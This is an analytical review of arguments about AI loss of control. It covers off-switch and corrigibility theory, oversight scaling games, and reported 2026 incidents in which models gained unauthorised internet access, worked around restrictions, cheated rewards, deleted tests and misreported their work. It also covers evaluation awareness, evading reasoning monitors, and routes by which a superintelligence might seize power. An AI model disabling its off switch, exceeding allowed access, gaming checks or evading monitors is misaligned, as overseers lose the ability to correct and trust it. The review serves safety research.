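An off switch would make many failures recoverable, provided the system didn't interfere with it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have reason to leave the switch alone. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off.

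Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is good. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a human who always chooses correctly will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better to leave the switch working because the human's choice depends on information the robot lacks.

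If the robot is certain that the action is good, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it gains nothing from the switch. And if the human sometimes makes the wrong choice, the robot may do better to bypass the switch.

| Robot's choice | Robot 60% sure the action is good | Robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a human who errs one time in ten | 5 | 8.5 |

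With these payoffs, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A superintelligent system would usually expect to be right more often than people, so this reason to defer would be weakest in the systems where people most wanted it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking them to preschool. They also studied a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but again found that a confident robot might not wait for an unreliable human.

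Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely unsure of itself, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot loses more of its usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that it could learn what the human wanted only from the human's use of the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what the human wanted, and then decide for itself.

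*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. An AI can always defer to a fully informed, perfectly rational human, but never needs to defer if it is fully informed itself. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can sometimes make the AI defer less. Even an AI that wants exactly what the human wants may therefore have reason to disable its off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will keep its switch only if it is uncertain about what they want, though uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee this.

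All these results assume that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to treat a shutdown command as information about its goal, only as a sign that people were about to stop it. The off-switch game therefore addresses how to keep a well-meaning system correctable, and offers little protection against one with the wrong basic goal.

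### The problem of corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build a system that accepts correction even if its goals are wrong. They call a system corrigible if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and makes sure any systems it builds are corrigible too.

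They doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make a system accept correction. A system meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but unsure how to do it, might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and then resist attempts to stop it from drugging everybody. It would be uncertain about which drug to use, but not about the flawed rule it uses to decide. They also rejected adding penalties for deception, because the system would still have reason to look for forms of manipulation that the definition of deception missed. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

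Suppose an agent has a shutdown button and values its normal work at 10. If shutting down after someone presses the button is worth only 4 to the agent, it has reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it has reason to get them to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent is indifferent only if shutting down is also worth 10. Because the value of its work will change over time, a method called utility indifference keeps adjusting the shutdown reward to match what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button.

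This adjustment ensures that the agent won't sacrifice anything to prevent or cause a shutdown, but it has two serious flaws. One is that the agent has no reason to preserve the shutdown system. If it writes software for heavy machinery, for example, it won't make even a tiny effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button, because the adjustment compensates it for any loss.

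The agent also has reason to shut itself down after bad news. Suppose it values heads on a coin toss at 10 and tails at 0. If it just watches the toss, it expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 if it isn't shut down. The method gives it the same value after a shutdown, so building the arm appears to guarantee 10. More dangerously, an agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

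Soares and colleagues concluded that no satisfactory solution yet existed. Nayebi has since developed an approach, described in *The Oversight Game* (2025), that provably meets a set of corrigibility criteria without relying on uncertainty. The approach ranks the agent's objectives in strict order, so that a lower objective can never outweigh a higher one. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) suggests making shutdown the AI's goal, so that it would switch itself off if it learned how to escape human control. Such an AI might instead manipulate people into shutting it down, although Goldstein considers this less serious than Soares and colleagues did. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets a more limited requirement, that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances.

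Even with a mathematical solution, developers would still have to train a neural network to behave that way. *The Veto Variable* describes a more direct approach proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If training consistently rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, corrigibility might become a trait that the system tends to preserve. This is closer to how companies build AI today, and it doesn't require a perfect formula. It could still fail through goal misgeneralisation, if the trait didn't carry over from training to a situation where the system had a real opportunity to escape control.

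### Learning from each generation

The main reply to the single-chance argument is that people won't have to go straight from today's AI to superintelligence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that is too strong to stop. If capability rises in small steps, developers can use a system they trust to check one that is slightly more capable. Once they trust the new system, they can use it to help check the next.

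People would also learn from earlier failures. The researcher Sam Marks, quoted in a response to *Irretrievability*, points out that AI systems may try to deceive people before becoming good at it, which would give developers a chance to study the problem. Carlsmith expects that people might catch AI systems attempting a takeover and learn from that. Kraus adds that cheap, fast models could continuously review a stronger system's memories, outputs and emails.

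Such monitoring could help even if it were unreliable. Suppose a monitor catches only one harmful action in ten. If a system takes ten such actions and the chances of catching them are independent, the monitor has a 65 percent chance of catching at least one. One detection may be enough, provided the first few actions don't cause irreversible harm and people respond to the warning. But a clever system might avoid small violations, so as not to be caught, until it could take one decisive step.

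Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people can learn from weaker AI, but he points out that NASA had also learned from earlier probes and still lost the Mars Observer. A commenter on his essay fairly describes the disagreement as quantitative, because it concerns how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky's analogies show that good preparation can fail, but not how often it would fail with AI.

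### Can weaker systems oversee stronger ones?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is usually more capable:

- Mafia: five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among the players.
- Debate: a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
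- Backdoor Code: one model hides a harmful flaw in a program, and another inspects the program.
- Wargames: an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model decides what happens.

The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. In an evenly balanced game, a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten times out of eleven. They then used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed through a chain of systems, each helping to make the next one trustworthy. For a chain spanning 400 points with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7 percent in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

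Debate did best because more capable models made better judges but gained almost no advantage as debaters. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger attackers were more likely to write flaws that worked, but they didn't hide them any better.

Adding more overseers doesn't always help, because every step has to succeed. In an evenly balanced game, a single overseer 400 points behind its opponent succeeds 9 percent of the time. Splitting that gap into two steps of 200 points lowers the chance of success to 6 percent, since each step succeeds only 24 percent of the time. If the rules give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, the chance of success is 50 percent with one step, 58 percent with two and 52 percent with four. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight tasks that favour the overseer from the start and reward its intelligence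 more than the opponent's.

These games are only rough evidence about real oversight. The models are now old, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and the debate game relied on the assumption that the debaters would not collude to fool the judge. Losing one game is much less serious than losing control of a system. But even the best result falls far short of the standards for other dangerous technologies. American regulators, for example, require a nuclear reactor to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage each year.

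Rapid self-improvement would weaken the case for learning step by step, because each step in capability would be larger. In a game that favors neither side, an overseer 100 Elo points behind its opponent succeeds 36 percent of the time, while one 400 points behind succeeds 9 percent of the time. Developers could build and test more systems in between, but testing them and understanding any failures would take time.

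AI could speed up this work by doing safety research itself. Hubinger strongly supports this plan, but notes that people would first have to align the AIs doing the research, and that a company in a race might run out of time before those AIs solved the remaining problems. Learning from each generation therefore works best if developers are willing to stop whenever their methods for checking AI fall behind, even if their competitors continue.

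## What does the behaviour of present systems show?

Developers can learn from each generation of AI only if they know how it behaves, and they got a lot of new evidence in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had taken unwanted actions on real computer systems. Most of these incidents did little harm, but people disagree sharply about what they imply for much stronger systems.

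An AI agent that does something unwanted may be pursuing a goal of its own, carrying its assigned task too far, or making a mistake. One way to check whether it has a goal of its own is to ask what it would do if somebody cancelled the task. A courier speeding to deliver on time would slow down if the delivery were cancelled, but one stealing the van would keep driving. Even an assigned task could lead to disaster if a superintelligent system pursued it without limits, as Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip maximiser does.

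### The incidents of 2026

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to computer systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. By September, Anthropic had identified four models that had reached the open internet in this way, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

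Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames the incidents on motivated reasoning by the models. Claude may have explained away signs that the internet was real and kept believing it was in a simulation. Anthropic also calls the models reckless because they would take harmful actions to solve a narrow exercise. The tests were confusing too, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. In these incidents, the models therefore got the facts wrong and also took an assigned task too far. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise suggests that the models in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases stuck to their assigned tests and did not pursue independent goals.

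In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions, including some on websites of US federal, state and local agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required payment or an access token, and exceeding the limits of Claude's own web tool. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The actions served work that somebody had given Claude, so they look like tasks carried too far. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the summer's incidents, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

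One case was closer to a mistake. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The task made this kind of action likely, and nothing suggests that Claude had any further aim. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, 81 days later, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports. Until the summer, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had finished,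 so it could easily miss an incident like this.

OpenAI halted some of its work three times. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. Persistence helps a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. If each action has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a rule, an agent that takes ten actions has about a 1 percent chance of breaking at least one rule, while an agent that takes a thousand has about a 63 percent chance.

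OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the next halt in August, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. Then, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. This is better evidence about containment than about the model's goals. OpenAI had tightened the isolation of its research systems over the summer, yet a model reached the internet soon afterwards. The access alone doesn't reveal what the model was pursuing, since the internet helps with almost any task.

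OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Deciding to give the order may take much longer. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flagged a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to check for a false alarm before they had to pause the work.

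GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI released in November, have a less dramatic fault. According to OpenAI's post *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An agent asked to summarise five reports, for example, might find only four and never mention the fifth. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The post also reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

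An omission like this could be a simple mistake, or training may have rewarded models for appearing to succeed. Some evidence for the second explanation comes from real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, used AI judges to examine 8,600 coding sessions. Agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8 percent of sessions from a public collection, and seriously weakened the checks on their work without permission in 1.9 percent. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and then said it had converted the tests. Both rates were close to zero in Transluce's own sessions, so the problem seems to vary a lot with the users, tasks and models involved.

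### Is there evidence of independent goals?

None of these cases clearly shows a system pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in an April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but that it had seen the model misbehave to complete tasks.

In case studies from the summer of 2026, Anthropic describes simulations in which models acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human co-worker. Researchers were looking for such behaviour, so the cases show that models can act this way but not how often they would in ordinary use.

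Anthropic's August report also describes an experiment on how a model comes to put its task above everything else. Researchers trained a Claude model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models behaved as badly.

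The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause severe misbehaviour. It also makes an assigned task harder to distinguish from an independent goal, because afterwards the model pursued high scores on whatever task it received. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to its real incidents but doesn't think they were the only cause. In a review that began in April, it flagged more than 10 percent of its training environments for problems such as opportunities to cheat, broken tasks and faulty settings.

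### Do models know when somebody is testing them?

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes test results harder to interpret. Anthropic had this problem in 2025 when it tested Haiku 4.5 in extreme fictional situations, including one about framing somebody for financial crimes. According to a passage Willison quotes, the model recognised the tests so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in similar real situations.

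Newer models show more awareness that they are being tested. Anthropic uses AI investigators to examine its models' internal activity and judge whether this awareness shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the investigators judged that it had in 32 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5 and 43 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how, or how much, awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test than its predecessor, according to its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in a November review.

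*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic experiment that did measure the effect. Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into harmful actions. It took none of the actions, but said in more than 80 percent of the scenarios that it suspected a test. The researchers then suppressed patterns in its internal activity that seemed to represent this suspicion. The model mentioned tests less often, and its rate of harmful actions rose as high as 8 or 9 percent, though it stayed between 0 and 5 percent for most of the patterns. Suppressing random patterns had neither effect.

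If a model fails none of 100 independent scenarios, we can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 percent. But if the model recognises some of the scenarios as tests, and those results are no evidence of how it behaves otherwise, we can count only the rest, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises.

| Scenarios the model did not recognise as tests | Upper limit on its failure rate after no failures |
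|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 5 | 45% |

Only about 20 scenarios went unrecognised as tests, so Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was compatible with the 8 or 9 percent failure rate that appeared later. But tests that a model recognises can still be informative. Even at its worst, the altered model failed no more often than its predecessor, which failed about 11 percent of the time. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its principles, and doesn't take the result as a sign of scheming.

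Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent has to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. Believing that it is in a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's summer incidents, Claude did harm partly because it believed that its targets were simulated.

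A high rate of evaluation awareness doesn't by itself show that a model is hiding something. But these results suggest that a model could look safer than it is by correctly guessing a test's purpose, and more capable models will probably guess correctly more often.

### Selsam's warning

In September, the OpenAI researcher Selsam published a bleaker view of the same trend. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) argues that researchers are losing the ability to test how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching or controlling it. Selsam predicts that future models will read the safety protocols and the code they run in, recognise any trap, and explain persuasively why people should trust them. He also predicts that companies will invent measures of alignment, and that the scores will rise as they do on every other benchmark. He thinks we may "already be at the highest capability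 level" at which reassuring results deserve any trust.

His wider argument resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn. He thinks models already pursue unintended goals by extreme means, and that the ability to overpower humanity would give them many more such means.

Selsam accepts that basic security could have prevented the attacks by groups of AI agents in 2026. But he argues that even someone who knew every security mistake would not have predicted how the agents behaved, including their willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group. He concludes that they had learned tendencies that were only correlated with reward during training. Better rewards might prevent similar attacks, but developers still wouldn't reliably get what they train for. He also worries that future models may give biased advice about alignment, which would undermine the plan to have AI solve it.

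Selsam treats bad behaviour as informative and good behaviour as nearly worthless evidence. This is partly justified, since a misaligned model could pass a test by imitating an aligned one, but it means that almost no future test result could count against his view. His claim that future experiments will teach us almost nothing new about unconstrained models is probably too strong. Anthropic learned something about Sonnet 4.5 even though the model recognised most of its tests, and researchers can study behaviour in ordinary use, as Zhang did. Selsam is more convincing about the most dangerous situation, because no coding session gives a model a real opportunity to escape human control permanently.

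### Reasons for reassurance

The same incidents also offer some reassurance. The companies noticed the failures, informed the people affected and changed their procedures. OpenAI paused valuable training, and Anthropic cut off a tool its staff used. These steps would have been much harder if models were already good at hiding their failures and resisting correction.

Some measures of conduct have also improved. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on one test, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. Hsu and Arnesen's finding that models behaved better in real use than in tests is more encouraging,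 because behaviour in real use matters most.

The calmer reading also has a weakness, because we know only about the failures that somebody noticed. Anthropic found its July incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the false police tip went unreported for more than eleven weeks. Finding small failures late is tolerable while the systems can't do much damage, but the same delay could be disastrous with a system that needed only a day to do something irreversible.

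### How far can researchers see inside a model?

Researchers would depend less on a model's outward behaviour if they could read what it was computing. At present, monitors rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act, and this reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. But monitors that see only a model's actions work better on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor, according to the news site Forkast.

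Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. This has proved difficult, and Lindsey explains in the December update that the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

One promising method translates a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic trained Claude to do this with its own activity, and the company now runs monitors based on translation tools in production. But a translation can be fluent and still wrong, and researchers have no independent account of the model's thinking to compare it with. Lindsey's team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

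A simpler method is to train a detector to recognise a particular pattern of internal activity. OpenAI runs such detectors on every token its monitored models produce and passes suspicious cases to more expensive AI investigators. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. A company in a close race might be tempted to skip monitoring to save that money.

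Detectors have limits too. Henry, who builds them, points out that they can detect a concept but not an intention. A model that is representing the concept of deception may be planning to deceive somebody, refusing to, or summarising a spy novel. Researchers have also reduced one detector's success rate to zero, though only when they had access to the detector or control over the model's training. Even an imperfect detector is useful if it tends to catch what other safeguards miss.

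Inspecting a model's internal activity can therefore already help explain an incident or catch some problems that wouldn't show up in a transcript, but it can't rule out dangerous goals.

### What this means for the five premises

The evidence most clearly supports the second premise, that training can produce goals nobody intended. Anthropic's cheating experiment shows this under controlled conditions, and the real incidents fit the same pattern. But the goals models have learned look more like an excessive drive to finish a task or score well on it than a lasting plan for the world. That drive could still be dangerous in a much stronger system, but we can't assume that greater capability would turn it into such a plan.

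The third premise, about gaining power and resisting correction, has weaker support. Models have worked around restrictions because doing so helped with a task, which is instrumental reasoning on a small scale. Outside simulations, these incidents do not show a model gathering resources for an aim that outlasted its task.

The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. People can still detect and correct failures in present systems, though often late and sometimes after tests have missed them. This becomes harder as models more often recognise that they are being tested and their reasoning becomes less readable, but better detectors and stricter containment make it easier. The incidents don't show whether these difficulties or the safeguards will grow faster as models become more capable.

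These incidents cannot settle the other two premises. Whether AI will pass human level in general depends on the forces behind its progress, and we can learn little about those from misbehaviour. The incidents also don't show whether a superintelligent system could prevail over people who opposed it, because none of the systems involved seriously tried to, and all of them ran on computers that their developers could still switch off.

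## Could a superintelligent system take control from people?

The argument's fifth premise is that a superintelligent system could prevail if its aims conflicted with human ones. Nobody can test this directly, so people on both sides argue from what intelligence has done for humans, what an AI system needs to keep running, and abilities that researchers can already measure, such as persuasion. Even if this premise is false, people might lose control by gradually handing over the work and decisions that now give them influence, without any AI system trying to take power.

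### What greater intelligence might provide

Suppose a system thinks 100 times faster than a person. If a government takes a week to decide how to respond to the system's first move, the system has the equivalent of almost two years to plan its next one. It could also copy itself. A human expert takes decades to raise and educate, but a copy of an AI system needs only enough chips to run on, and one company's chips might already support the equivalent of millions of researchers. Copies with the same goal could share what they learned and wouldn't have to bargain with one another, as people in large organisations do.

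Research could matter most, because a new weapon or a way into protected computers might cancel out the human advantage in numbers. Bostrom calls a lead big enough to dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. Whether anyone gets one depends on how the length of the lead compares with the time the crucial progress takes. If one developer is six months ahead, and the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes three months, the leader finishes before its rival starts. If the step takes five years, the leader is only a tenth of the way through when its rival starts.

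The AI, rather than its developer, might hold the advantage. No authority currently stands above countries. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with such a lead could change that, but that a superintelligence outside human control might itself become that authority.

### Intelligence and power

The best-known case against this picture is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that the debate should be about power, "the ability to modify one's environment", not intelligence. Human power has grown enormously because people have built better tools and institutions, while their brains have changed little. AI is one of those tools, so the relevant comparison is between an AI system and people who use AI.

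Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI progress to continue, but they argue that AI affects the world only when people put it to use, which takes much longer than inventing it. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, users have to learn what it is good for, and organisations and laws have to adapt. In a World Bank talk with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of factory owners, who gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Self-driving cars also took decades, because developers had to test each improvement on real roads, where a mistake could kill somebody.

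Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Even a superintelligent system may have to wait for a laboratory result or a new factory.

Chance also limits what a superintelligent system could do. More calculation wins more chess games because chess involves no luck, but elections and wars depend on events that nobody can foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting such events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If a plan for seizing power has ten independent steps, and chance limits even a perfect planner to 90 percent odds on each, the plan will work at most 35 percent of the time. A human planner with 70 percent odds on each step would succeed only 3 percent of the time, so intelligence helps a great deal, but the odds are still poor.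 A good planner would try to improve them by choosing a plan with fewer steps and changing course when a step failed.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main reply, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives quickly. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI tools that predict sepsis, but in one study 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their employers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. The two figures count different things, and neither measures how much the doctors relied on the answers.

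The risk of a takeover depends much less on whether the average user adopts AI than on whether a few important users do. AI Futures Project names AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already give their models a large share of their own work, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't keep a superintelligent system away from the computers used to build its successors. Although slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual economic change, it is only weak evidence that a dangerous system would lack access to anything important.

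The reply also disputes the speed limits. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades because the AI learned inefficiently from experience. A better learner might need far less experience. This is a fair point about learning, but building a factory takes concrete, machines and electricity even if its designer never makes a mistake.

AI Futures Project accepts that chance makes some forecasting errors unavoidable, but sees no reason to think the best humans have already reached the limit of accuracy. Anyone who thought in 1980 that professional pundits were the best possible forecasters would have been wrong, because researchers later found "superforecasters" who did better, and then ways of combining forecasts that did better still.

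Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. Their judgement looks weaker now that METR has found AI speeding up research at Anthropic, although a doubling in pace is still far from an intelligence explosion.

### What an AI system needs from the physical world

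An AI system needs more than intelligence to keep running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things an advanced system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. People currently build and maintain all of them, so a system that destroyed society now would soon lose its electricity.

This is a strong argument against a sudden attack by a system like today's, but a weaker one against a patient system, which could wait until machines did more of the maintenance or keep people doing it. Dictators rule through the soldiers, officials and engineers who carry out their orders, and an AI system that could pay, deceive or threaten enough people might likewise not need robots.

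Still, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that besides ability, the system would need freedom to act, access to important systems, the means to keep operating, skill at strategy, and weak safeguards. They stress that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't establish the others. For example, proving a famous theorem would show that a model is capable, but not that anyone would let it run a power grid.

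Gruetzemacher argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if they build defences on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. They could, for instance, require cryptographic authorisation for autonomous machines and put emergency switches for the power supply under physical human control. He draws on work by two RAND researchers, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who suggest that good security would force a superintelligent system to use riskier methods, such as persuading people, with a significant chance of failure or detection.

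These defences have to be in place beforehand, and using them could do great harm. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down the power supply could affect life support for billions of people. Even a working off switch becomes harder to use as a society depends more on the system. A government might hesitate until it was too late, especially if it wasn't sure that the AI was to blame.

Other AI systems might also keep a dangerous one in check. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived, which would leave several systems of similar strength. That would make domination by a single system less likely. But it would not necessarily leave people in charge, because the systems might cooperate with one another or fight in ways that people could neither follow nor stop.

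Writers on takeover have often neglected these practical questions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few discussed infrastructure, institutions or politics. Their search ended in September 2024 and left out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Even so, the fifth premise seems to have received less careful study than it needs.

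### How persuasive is AI?

Persuasion is the claimed advantage with the best evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI or human persuader. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

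| Persuader | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not significantly improve their results.

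The AI's advantage came from giving people more reasons than a human has time to type. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. So these models don't seem to have found arguments that no human could think of. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

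The same group also compared how well AI and professional canvassers raise money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers by 7. The donors gave up their own money, so this is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it isn't strong, because the sums were tiny and many people are glad to help children. Persuading someone to betray an employer would be much harder.

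Most of the effect on opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no effect on new donations after about four and a half months.

Outside an experiment, people can also avoid the conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group also used an ordinary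 chatbot but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive three-question measure detected a very small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points, but the researchers measured this immediately afterwards, and Hackenburg's results suggest that much of it would fade.

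The covert chatbot had few opportunities to mention basic income, even though the researchers had picked a topic that comes up easily. After five weeks, it had mentioned it to only a third of its users. The researchers then added suggested questions and economic news to the site to encourage such conversations, but 40 percent of the group still never saw a mention.

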